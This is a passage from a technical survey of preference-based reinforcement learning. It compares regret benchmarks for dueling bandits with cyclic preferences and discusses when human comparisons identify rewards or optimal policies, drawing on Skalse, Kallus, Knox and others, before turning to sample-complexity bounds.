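The proof's range excludes this example, since $\eta = 100$ has the same effect as multiplying every reward by 100, but the equivalence also fails inside that range. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the only two policies are a certain reward of 0.1 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.101 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has a slightly higher value, 0.101, but wins only 49.9% of comparisons. Always taking the certain reward therefore gives zero preference regret and a reward regret of 0.001 per round, so no constant factor can relate the two.

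The possible loss is small when all trajectory rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over the resulting reward differences. Suppose $\pi^\star$ wins no more than half its comparisons with some policy $\pi$. Each unit of reward by which $\pi^\star$ leads raises its win probability above ½ by at least 0.231, and each unit by which it trails lowers that probability below ½ by at most 0.25. Averaged over all comparisons, its lead can therefore exceed its deficit by at most 8.2%. Since the average deficit is below ½ whenever the average lead is larger, the value of $\pi$ is at most 0.041 below that of $\pi^\star$. This bound applies to the von Neumann winner, because no policy wins more than half its comparisons with it.

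None of this affects the regret bounds that Pacchiano and colleagues prove, because they estimate the reward from verdicts on sampled trajectories and bound reward regret directly. Only the translation into win probability relies on the other definition.

### Regret when preferences may be cyclic

Reward regret is defined only if there is a hidden reward, and strong and weak regret only if there is a Condorcet winner. The earlier cyclic matrix has neither. In it, A beats B with probability 0.9, and B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each. Its von Neumann winner plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

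**The von Neumann winner as a fixed benchmark.** Chen and colleagues define regret against a policy $\pi^\star$ that wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy, in other words a von Neumann winner:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\big(P(\pi^\star \succ \pi_k) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(P(\pi^\star \succ \pi'_k) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

In the cyclic matrix, this benchmark ties with A, B and C, so every learner has zero regret. This includes a learner that always plays B, even though A beats B 90% of the time. More generally, any policy that the von Neumann winner plays with positive probability must tie with it, so a learner can run that policy forever without regret.

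A sublinear bound therefore means only that the learner's policies seldom lose to $\pi^\star$. Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop* as finding the von Neumann winner, but this kind of regret bound does not establish that. The bound is much more informative when a Condorcet winner beats every alternative by a clear margin, because the learner can then have small regret only if it runs that winner in most rounds.

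**The best reply to the learner's own play.** Dudík and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the benchmark afterwards. Using the margin $M(\pi, \pi') = 2P(\pi \succ \pi') - 1$, their regret for policies is

$$R_{\text{reply}}(K) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac12\Big[M(\pi, \pi_k) + M(\pi, \pi'_k)\Big].$$

Regret compares the learner with the single policy $\pi$ that would have done best against everything the learner ran, and it is measured as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. In the bandit setting, each round's term compares the action $\pi$ would have chosen with the learner's two actions. The definition makes sense even if preferences change from round to round.

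A learner that always plays A has a regret of 0.2 per round, because C would have beaten it 60% of the time. Always playing B gives a regret of 0.8 per round, and playing the von Neumann winner gives zero. A sublinear bound means that, on average, no fixed policy would have beaten the learner's play much more than half the time, but this need not hold in individual rounds. For example, a learner that repeats the sequence A, B, C, C, C, C, comparing each policy with itself, has zero regret after every six rounds, even though some policy would have won at least 60% of the time in each round.

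Dudík and colleagues note that, under the assumptions of the original dueling-bandit work, their regret matches the older definition based on a Condorcet winner up to constant factors. The existence of a Condorcet winner does not guarantee this by itself. In the matrix where A narrowly beats B and C, always playing C gives a regret of 0.02 per round when measured against A, the Condorcet winner, but 0.8 when measured against B, the best reply to C. The definitions agree if the Condorcet winner also has the highest win probability against each opponent, because it is then always the best reply.

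**The duality gap.** Wang and colleagues measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium in the game in which each player tries to win the comparison:

$$\mathrm{DGap}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi_2) - \min_{\pi} P(\pi_1 \succ \pi).$$

The benchmark for each policy is its strongest opponent. For a policy paired with itself, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{DGap}(\pi, \pi) = 2\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - 1,$$

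which is the margin by which the strongest opponent beats $\pi$. If the gap is $\varepsilon$, then $\pi$ wins at least $½ - \varepsilon/2$ of its comparisons with any policy, and a gap of zero means that $\pi$ is a von Neumann winner.

The duality gap measures a single policy, so it does not reflect how bad the learner's earlier policies were. That is reasonable if only paid raters see those policies, but not if every trial affects a customer or a patient. If a learner runs the same policy in every round, the gap equals the per-round regret defined by Dudík and colleagues.

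**Borda regret.** The benchmark can also be the policy with the highest Borda score, $B^\star$. The regret is then

$$R_{\text{Borda}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac12\Big[\big(B^\star - B(\pi_k)\big) + \big(B^\star - B(\pi'_k)\big)\Big],$$

and the unit is average win probability against the other policies on the list. A sublinear bound means that the learner's policies do almost as well against a randomly chosen opponent as the Borda winner does. In the cyclic matrix the Borda scores are 0.65 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.5 for C. The von Neumann winner scores $(0.65 + 0.35)/6 + 0.5 \times 2/3 = 0.5$ on average, so its Borda regret is 0.15 per round.

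The figures below are per round, for a learner that uses the same policy in both places every time.

| Measure | Benchmark | Always A | Always B | Always C | von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of Chen and colleagues | von Neumann winner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borda regret | Borda winner (A) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Regret of Dudík and colleagues; duality gap | Strongest opponent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

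Always playing A gives zero Borda regret but a duality gap of 0.2, while the von Neumann winner has zero duality gap but a Borda regret of 0.15 per round. A learner cannot get both down to zero, so a claim that an algorithm has small regret is meaningful only if the benchmark is specified. The same problem can occur without a cycle. In the matrix where A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner, always playing A gives zero strong regret but a Borda regret of 0.185 per round.

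Even with the same benchmark, regret can differ depending on how a policy's score is averaged. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) includes a policy's comparison with itself in the average. For the cyclic matrix, this gives scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and lowers the von Neumann winner's regret from 0.15 to 0.10. The convention multiplies every difference by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, but the constants in regret bounds that use different conventions are comparable only after a conversion.

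Tsuchiya and colleagues also extend Borda regret to several steps. At each state, the learner picks two options, sees which one wins and moves to a next state that may depend on the pair. For example, the items a website recommends may affect what the user looks for next. The loss at each step depends on the Borda scores of the two options at that state. Because these losses add up over the episode, there is an ordinary value function even when the preferences are cyclic. The benchmark is the fixed policy with the smallest total loss over all episodes. It need not pick the Borda winner at every state, because a slightly worse pair now may lead to better states later.

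### From cumulative regret to a single policy

Many applications need one policy to deploy after learning, rather than good average performance during learning. An algorithm with a regret bound can provide such a policy, but how to extract it depends on the kind of regret.

If there is a hidden reward, the learner can pick one of its past policies at random and keep it, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Because shortfalls are never negative, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most twice the average with probability at least one half. The same method works for Borda regret when preferences are stable, because a randomly chosen policy's expected Borda score is also the average over past policies. If preferences change arbitrarily, a bound on past regret does not guarantee anything about how the chosen policy will do later.

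Even when weak regret is low, picking at random from each pair can fail badly. If every pair contained the best policy and the worst one, the learner would pick the worst policy half the time, so it needs further evidence about which of the two is better.

For general preferences, the usual method is to let two learning algorithms compete. Wang and colleagues run two copies of an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change in every episode. In round $k$, the copies choose policies $\pi_k$ and $\pi'_k$, and a rater compares the resulting trajectories. The first copy receives a reward of 1 if its trajectory wins and 0 if it loses, and the second copy receives the opposite. Their theorem assumes that the rater looks only at the final states, for example to judge how clean a kitchen is.

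Suppose that each copy's total reward is within $K\delta$ of what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents. Let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that draws one of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ at random at the start of each episode, let $\bar\pi'$ be the same for the second copy, and let $W$ be the first copy's average win probability. Then

$$W \ge \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi') - \delta \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - W \ge \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) - \delta.$$

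Adding these gives

$$\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) + \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi') \le 1 + 2\delta.$$

The second term is at least ½ because $\bar\pi'$ ties with itself. Therefore no policy can beat $\bar\pi$ with probability above $½ + 2\delta$, so the duality gap of $\bar\pi$ is at most $4\delta$. If $\delta = 0.01$, no policy beats $\bar\pi$ more than 52% of the time. If the regret of each copy is at most $\beta\sqrt{K}$, then $\delta = \beta/\sqrt{K}$, and $16\beta^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough for a gap of $\varepsilon$.

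Dudík and colleagues use the same idea for contextual bandits. They average the distributions over policies that one of the two competing algorithms used, and the average is an approximate von Neumann winner. Their definition of an $\varepsilon$-approximate von Neumann winner is equivalent to a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$, so the two guarantees are directly comparable.

The deployed policy must make a new draw in each episode. In the cyclic matrix, drawing one policy from the von Neumann winner and keeping it gives an expected gap of 0.3. With a hidden reward, drawing once gives the same expected shortfall as drawing in every episode. The learner's last policy may also have a large gap, because the theorem covers only the average.

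Storing thousands of policies and drawing from them is awkward, so Wang and colleagues show how to replace the mixture, in problems with few states and actions, with one policy that depends only on the current state and step. The learner runs the mixture, counts how often it takes each action in each state at each step, and chooses actions with those frequencies. This at most doubles the allowed duality gap and requires more episodes but no more comparisons. Their lemma gives the number of episodes as order $SA/\varepsilon^2$, but the proof requires an extra factor of $H^2$ because it allows an error of only $\varepsilon/(2H)$ at each step.

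A learner can also turn a good final policy into a regret bound by exploring first and then using the policy it found to choose both actions in each comparison. Dudík and colleagues do this with their more efficient algorithms. If $m$ rounds of exploration give a gap of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the total regret over $K$ rounds is roughly $m + K/\sqrt{m}$. This is smallest when $m$ is about $K^{2/3}$, so regret grows like $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$. Converting a regret bound into a guarantee on the final policy loses less.

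### Why a high win rate against one opponent is not enough

Researchers often report progress as a new policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, such as an earlier version. The duality gap takes the maximum over all opponents, so a win rate against one of them cannot show that the gap is small. For example, in the cyclic matrix, A beats B 90% of the time but loses to C 60% of the time.

Changing the opponent can also change the ranking. Policy A is the best choice against B, B is the best against C, and C is the best against A. None of the three is a von Neumann winner, even though each is the best choice against some opponent.

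If a hidden reward exists and each policy always produces its own fixed trajectory, the ranking of policies no longer depends on the opponent, but a high win rate still isn't evidence that a policy is optimal. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\eta = 1$, a policy that wins 90% of the time is 2.2 units of reward ahead of its opponent. The best policy might be 10 units ahead of the same opponent, which leaves a shortfall of 7.8.

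A single opponent can, however, show that a policy is far from a von Neumann winner. If an opponent beats $\pi$ with probability $p > ½$, the duality gap is at least $2p - 1$. To show that the gap is small, one has to find the strongest opponent or prove a bound on how often any opponent can win. Finding the strongest opponent is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward for a trajectory is its chance of beating one drawn from $\pi$. If a search finds no opponent that beats $\pi$, it may be because $\pi$ is good or because the search was poor.

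## Can comparisons identify the optimal policy when they cannot identify the reward?

When no reward function explains the preferences, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the von Neumann winner in a known environment, because they reveal the win probabilities that determine it. A hidden reward is harder to identify, because several rewards may fit every answer that raters would ever give. This ambiguity doesn't matter if all of those rewards have the same optimal policies. Otherwise, the learner can't determine which policy is best from any amount of this kind of data.

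Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, made this precise. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that maps each possible reward $R$ to the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. For noiseless comparisons, $f(R)$ is a ranking of trajectories. For noisy ones, it is the preference probability of every pair. If the hidden reward is $R^*$, the learner can rule out every reward with $f(R) \neq f(R^*)$, but it cannot choose among those that remain. A second function $g$ gives what the learner wants to know, such as the set of optimal policies. The data suffice if

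$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all rewards } R_1, R_2.$$

A plain ranking of the three coffees fails this test, because rewards that fit the ranking can favour different routes.

### Three ways to change a reward

In this framework, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ applies to a single step, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. Later rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step.

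Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with zero for terminal states, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Suppose the corridor has potential 1, the kitchen and the office have potential 0, and there is no discounting. The coffee robot then earns 1 extra for entering the corridor and 1 less for handing over the coffee, so the total for a hot cup is still 2. In general, the added terms cancel along the trajectory, except that every trajectory loses the potential of its first state. The agent can't influence this loss, so optimal policies stay the same, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Comparing trajectories with different first states can reveal the change, unless all the initial states have the same potential.

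Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Changing the coffee rewards from 2, 1 and 0 to 20, 10 and 0 multiplies every policy's value by ten, so the corridor is still the better route. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known scale $\eta = 1$, the learner can tell the two sets of rewards apart, because raters would prefer hot coffee to lukewarm 73% of the time under the smaller rewards and 99.995% of the time under the larger ones. If $\eta$ is unknown, the learner can identify only the product $\eta r$, which is enough to find the optimal policy.

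A monotonic transformation preserves only the order of the single-step rewards. (The version that Skalse and colleagues use also keeps zero at zero.) For example, changing the coffee rewards from 2, 1, 0 to 1.1, 1, 0 preserves their order but makes the courtyard the better route. Even the ranking of trajectories can change. If one trajectory earns 1 twice and another earns 3 once, the second has the higher total. Raising each 1 to 2 preserves the order of the single-step rewards, but the first trajectory now has the higher total, 4 to 3.

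The first two changes are far from the only harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that $R'$ has the same optimal policies as $R$ exactly when there is a function $\Psi$ on states such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R$ and for no others. Here $S'$ is the random next state and $\Psi$ serves as the new value function. The shortfall for a suboptimal action can be any positive amount, so a learner that only wants to act optimally needs to know which actions are worse, but not how much worse.

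### What each kind of comparison determines

The table gives the results for comparisons. A fragment is any finite stretch of experience. "Noisy" means that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known scale. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Enough for optimal policies in the training environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
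| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal initial potentials; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries | The same, and positive scaling | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments or whole trajectories | At least positive scaling, often much more | Not in general |

"Yes" refers to the agent's behaviour in states that it can reach.

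The first row allows fragments of any length, including zero. An empty fragment has a reward of zero by definition, so comparing it with a single step reveals the size of that step's reward. This is why the row seems to contradict the earlier point that comparisons never reveal a constant added to every trajectory. Real raters hardly ever make that comparison. They usually compare segments of equal length, which hides any constant added to every step.

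When noiseless comparisons are between fragments, how ambiguous the reward remains depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons can never detect multiplication of the reward by a positive constant, and that they always detect any change that isn't a monotonic transformation, apart from changes to impossible steps. They also show that some environments reach each of these limits. Comparing fragments of different lengths can reduce the ambiguity. For example, suppose two steps have positive rewards and there is no discounting. If a rater ranks three repetitions of the first step above two repetitions of the second, the first reward must be more than two-thirds of the second. For whole trajectories, the paper lists some changes that noiseless comparisons cannot detect but leaves the complete list as an open problem.

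The third row follows from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and shows that comparisons between lotteries can identify the optimal policy without noise. Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories are also enough when the environment is deterministic.

### When the environment changes

A learner may collect comparisons in one environment and use the fitted reward in another, for example when engineers train a robot in simulation. Potential shaping and positive scaling preserve optimal policies under any transition probabilities. Noisy comparisons of trajectories, or comparisons of arbitrary lotteries over them, therefore still identify the optimal policies after the probabilities change, provided that every step the agent can now reach was already reachable during training. If the robot never spilled coffee in simulation, the comparisons contain no information about how bad a spill is.

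Other kinds of data are worse at identifying the optimal policy. Suppose a learner knows only that taking the corridor is worth 1.6 on average when the corridor is clear 80% of the time. Rewards of 2 for a clear corridor and 0 for a blocked one fit this, but so do 1.5 for clear and 2 for blocked, since 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. If the robot moves to a busier building, where the corridor is clear only 30% of the time, the first pair of rewards makes the corridor worth 0.6 and the second makes it worth 1.85. The courtyard is worth 1, so the robot should take the courtyard under the first pair and the corridor under the second.

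Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves these averages S′-redistribution. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that such a change can give an action any expected reward in the new environment if the action's transition probabilities have changed. The theorem applies to all data that can be computed from a Q-function, such as demonstrations by an optimal expert. A Q-function gives the expected total reward for taking an action in a state and following some policy afterwards.

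Comparisons of single trajectories avoid this problem because a rater who compares a hot cup with a cold one reveals the two cups' rewards separately. But if raters compare only the lotteries that the robot's own policies produce in the training environment, their answers depend only on values, and redistribution becomes undetectable again. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments as one remedy. In the example, learning that the corridor is worth 0.6 in the busier building gives a second equation, and only rewards of 2 and 0 satisfy both equations.

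### Noiseless raters and unknown link functions

Wang and colleagues show in two lemmas how comparisons of trajectories can fail to identify the optimal policy even when the learner knows the environment exactly. Both lemmas use three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, ordered from worst to best. One action leads to $b$ for certain, and the other leads to $c$ with probability $p$ and to $a$ otherwise.

The first lemma concerns raters who never make mistakes, and the coffee ranking is an instance of it. Let $a$ have reward 0, $c$ have reward 1 and $b$ have reward $u$. The gamble has expected reward $p$, so $b$ is better exactly when $u > p$. The ranking implies only that $u$ lies between 0 and 1, so it does not determine which is better for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. A link function that is nearly but not exactly flat does allow identification, though it requires many more comparisons.

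The second lemma concerns raters who make mistakes and whose link function is unknown. Suppose that $b$ beats $a$ with probability 0.6, $c$ beats $b$ with probability 0.8, and $c$ beats $a$ with probability 6/7. These probabilities fit a logistic link exactly, because the odds are 1.5, 4 and 6 to 1, and $1.5 \times 4 = 6$. With $\eta = 1$, the rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0, 0.405 and 1.792. The same probabilities also fit an increasing link that equals 0.6 at a difference of 1, 0.8 at 2 and 6/7 at 3, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

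Suppose the gamble gives $c$ with probability 0.28. Under the logistic link, it is worth 0.28 × 1.792 ≈ 0.50, more than $b$'s 0.405. Under the other link, it is worth 0.84, less than $b$'s 1. The best action therefore differs between the two explanations, even though they give the same value for every preference probability.

| Assumption about the link | Values of $p$ above which the gamble is better |
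|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.226 |
| Values of 0.6, 0.8 and 6/7 at differences of 1, 2 and 3 | 0.333 |
| Any increasing link | Somewhere between 0 and 0.5 |
| Increasing, and flatter at larger differences | Somewhere between 0.18 and 0.25 |

The last two rows show that partial knowledge of the link still helps. If the link is increasing, the gap between $c$ and $b$ must be larger than the gap between $b$ and $a$, because raters detect the first gap more reliably. A gamble that gives $c$ at least half the time is therefore always better than $b$. If the link also flattens as differences grow, as the logistic curve does, the gap between $c$ and $b$ must be between 3 and 4.5 times the gap between $b$ and $a$. The gamble is then better than $b$ at $p = 0.28$, but at $p = 0.2$ either could be better.

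Wang and colleagues' own example uses win probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903 and compares the logistic link with a piecewise-linear one. The printed proof gives the gamble a 0.39 chance of the best outcome, but both rewards then favour the sure outcome. The argument works if the chance is 0.61 instead.

### Identifying the link from more outcomes

Three outcomes are too few to determine the shape of the link, but a fourth can separate the two explanations above. Suppose an outcome $d$ beats $b$ with probability 0.6. Since $b$ beats $a$ equally often, $d$ must be as far above $b$ as $b$ is above $a$. Under the second link, $d$ has reward 2, 1 below $c$, so $c$ should beat $d$ 60% of the time. Under the logistic link, the odds of $c$ over $d$ are 4/1.5, so $c$ should win 73% of the time.

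Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, turns this idea into a theorem for the one-step case, where raters compare two responses to the same prompt and the link is completely unknown. Suppose that two rewards, each with its own link, fit all the data. If $u$ is the difference between two responses under one reward, the difference under the other must be $m(u)$ for some increasing function $m$, because both differences have to produce the same win probability. Now take three responses. The difference between the first and third is the sum of the two smaller differences, and this is true under both rewards, so

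$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

If this holds for enough values of $u$ and $v$, the only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero. The two rewards then differ only by positive scaling and by a constant for each prompt. Neither affects the policy that Kallus wants to find, which has the highest expected reward among policies within a fixed distance of a reference policy. The conclusion doesn't apply to the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ because that example satisfies the equation for only one pair of differences.

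"Enough values" is a strong requirement. Theorem 3 requires every sufficiently small difference $v$ to occur together with every possible $u$, in sets of three responses that raters compare in all pairs. A large and varied collection of prompts might come close to this, but a handful of possible outcomes cannot. The argument also requires the link to be the same for every prompt. If raters judge jokes less consistently than arithmetic, equal win probabilities do not imply equal reward differences. Finally, the argument assumes one reward for all raters, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that populations with very different welfare can produce identical comparisons.

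When the theorem's conditions hold, the learner can fit the policy and the link together. Kallus's simplest method chooses the policy and increasing link that make the observed answers most likely. Theorem 4 proves that the chosen policy converges to the target policy under further technical conditions, but it does not give a convergence rate.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) works without identifying the link. The algorithm makes a small random change to the current policy's parameters and generates several pairs of batches, each pair with one batch of $D$ trajectories from the old policy and one of $D$ from the new policy. Raters say which batch in each pair has the higher average reward. If the new policy wins most of the votes, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. Because this update depends only on which policy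 has the higher value, the method works for any increasing link with a positive slope at zero, given some smoothness.

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' lemma because batches provide information that single trajectories don't. Comparing a batch of $b$ with a batch that contains $c$ 28% of the time and $a$ otherwise directly resolves the question that the three win probabilities left open. The guarantee covers only differences in value above a threshold of order $H/\sqrt{D}$, up to logarithmic factors. It also ensures only that the resulting policy is approximately stationary, meaning that small changes to its parameters hardly alter its value, which may be well below the optimum.

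Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, first with a logistic link and then with a linear one. Each result is the average final reward over 50 random seeds. The baseline algorithm, ZPG, always assumes a logistic link.

| Robot | Algorithm | Logistic raters | Linear raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 |
| HalfCheetah | Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 |
| Hopper | ZPG | 3,079 | 2,831 |
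| Hopper | Sign-SZPO | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did clearly worse when it assumed the wrong link, but it still learned useful behaviour. The simulated raters compared single trajectories instead of batches, and these environments involved little chance. The results are therefore evidence about robustness to a wrong link, but provide little evidence about gambles like the one above.

### Raters who judge decisions instead of rewards

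The analysis so far assumes that raters judge a segment by its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge something else. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters are indifferent, but most people would surely prefer the first.

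Their alternative is the regret preference model, in which raters prefer the segment that departs less from optimal behaviour. This "regret" describes how a rater judges a segment and is separate from the learner's accumulated regret. When the environment involves no chance, the regret of a segment $\zeta$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\zeta) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(r(\zeta) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

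where $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the two steps away have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The probability of preferring one segment is a logistic function of the difference in regret, so raters prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the model removes the effect of luck by having each step contribute $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the expected loss from choosing action $a$ instead of an optimal one.

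Knox and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that unlimited comparisons of all segments of a fixed length identify the set of optimal policies if raters follow this model. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. The top-ranked segments are therefore those with only optimal actions, and the learner can use them to find the optimal actions in each state. The proof assumes only that raters prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time and have no preference when the regrets are equal. It therefore covers noiseless raters and unknown link functions, the two cases in which Wang and colleagues' lemmas rule out identification from summed rewards.

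Knox and colleagues also give counterexamples to identification under the usual model. The first has the same structure as the noiseless lemma. A safe action earns 0, and a gamble earns −10 or a prize with equal probability. A noiseless ranking of the outcomes is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is the better action only if the prize is 11. Raters who follow the regret model would prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe outcome if the prize were 11, and the safe outcome to both if it were 9.

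Comparisons of short segments can fail to identify the optimal policy even when nothing is random. For example, an agent might be able to finish a task directly in one step with a reward of −2, or by a two-step detour with a reward of −0.5 per step. The detour is better. If each detour step had a reward of −1.5, finishing directly would be better, but noiseless raters who compare single steps would still rank the steps the same way.

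Noise reveals the difference between those two cases, but not a constant added to every step. If 1.5 is added to the original cost of each step, the detour costs 4 in total and the direct finish costs 3.5, so the best policy changes even though every difference between single steps stays the same. A constant per step is harmless only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. In a task that ends at a goal, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes it optimal never to reach it. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length.

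The last counterexample concerns the discount factor. Comparisons between one-step segments contain no information about how much future rewards count, and different discount factors can favour different policies, so the learner has to get the discount factor from another source.

Identification under the regret model requires much stronger assumptions about raters. Raters have to recognise optimal behaviour, whereas one attraction of preference-based learning was that a rater need not be good at the task. They also have to ignore luck. Under the model, a rater would be indifferent between a hot cup brought through a clear corridor and a cold cup brought through a blocked one, because the robot made the same good decision both times. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on the question. If people judge outcomes, the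 version of regret without the correction for luck may describe them better, but the identification result does not hold for that version in environments where chance affects outcomes.

Ignoring luck also limits what the learner can do in a new environment. Since this kind of regret can be computed from the optimal Q-function, Skalse and colleagues' results imply that it cannot be used to detect redistribution of reward between possible outcomes. Rewards of 1.5 for a clear corridor and 2 for a blocked one would fit the raters' answers as well as rewards of 2 and 0, but a robot that learned the first pair might take the wrong route in the busier building.

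### Evidence from human raters

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants drove a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, and hitting a sheep gave −50. Each step gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Participants learned these rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 participants remained.

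The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on held-out data, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the participants' actual answers. The improvement over summed reward is real but small, and both models leave most of the variation unexplained. In a separate test that held the difference in summed reward constant, people still favoured segments that ended in better positions relative to where they began, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

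They also used each model to learn a reward from the answers, computed the best policy for that reward, and evaluated the policy with the true reward. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, summed reward led to policies worse than choosing actions at random.

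This is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads as well as the reward it contains, but weaker evidence for the full regret model. The van always moved as intended, so the study couldn't show whether people ignore luck, which identification requires when outcomes are random. The participants had also just learned the reward function, and the grid was small enough for them to judge which moves were sensible. Raters of long or technical work may be much worse at recognising optimal behaviour.

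### Learning a policy directly from the regret model

Fitting a reward with the regret model is expensive, because the optimal values change whenever the reward does. Knox and colleagues approximate them using a fixed set of previously computed policies. Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the reward from the calculation. It assumes that the optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$. Under that assumption, the advantage of an action, which is the negative of its regret, satisfies

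$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Substituting this into the regret model gives

$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{\zeta_1} \log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \alpha \sum_{\zeta_2} \log \pi^*(a \mid s)\Big),$$

with one term for each step of a segment. The learner can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly, by maximum likelihood. The constant that caused trouble for summed rewards is no longer free, because adding it to every $\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$ would stop the action probabilities from summing to one. The method still depends on raters judging decisions as the regret model describes, and the exact formula requires a logistic link, which the identification theorem did not.

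Knox and other co-authors later examined what happens when raters follow the regret model but the learner fits a summed reward. The two models have the same mathematical form, so the learner ends up with the advantage function and treats it as a reward. If every episode has the same length, maximising this reward still leads to optimal actions in the training environment, because an optimal action has an advantage of zero and any other action has a negative one. If episodes can end early, the undetermined constant matters again, and a positive constant can make the agent put off finishing. The advantage function also depends on the training environment's transition probabilities, so a policy that maximises it in another environment may be far from optimal.

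## How many comparisons are needed when a hidden reward generates the preferences?

If a hidden reward generates the preferences through a known link function, unlimited noisy comparisons of trajectories identify the optimal policies. But raters' time is limited, so it matters how many comparisons a learner needs to find a policy whose value is within ε of the highest. The bounds below omit constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how this number grows with the size of the problem but are a poor guide to the actual number needed.

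### Working backwards from the last step

Xu and colleagues describe their analysis as the first to give bounds of this kind for general preference-based reinforcement learning. Their simpler algorithm needs a simulator that can start an episode in any state.

The algorithm works backward from the last step of the episode to the first. At each state in the last step, it treats the $A$ available actions as the arms of a dueling bandit and finds one that is close to the best. It does the same at each earlier step, but to compare two actions there, it takes each once and then follows the policy it has already found until the end of the episode. A rater judges which of the two partial trajectories is better. The proof that an optimal policy exists uses the same backward induction, with a complete ranking instead of noisy duels.

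The bound comes from dividing the permitted error among the steps. A policy's shortfall in value is the sum of what it loses through its choice of action at each of the $H$ steps, so the total stays below ε if each choice loses at most $\varepsilon/H$. Under Assumption 1, a policy's lead in win probability is at least $C_0$ times its lead in value. It is therefore enough that no other action beats the chosen one with probability above $½ + C_0\varepsilon/H$. A good dueling bandit algorithm reaches an accuracy of $x$ among $A$ actions with about $A/x^2$ comparisons. With $x$ proportional to $\varepsilon/H$, that makes $H^2A/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons at each state and

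$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

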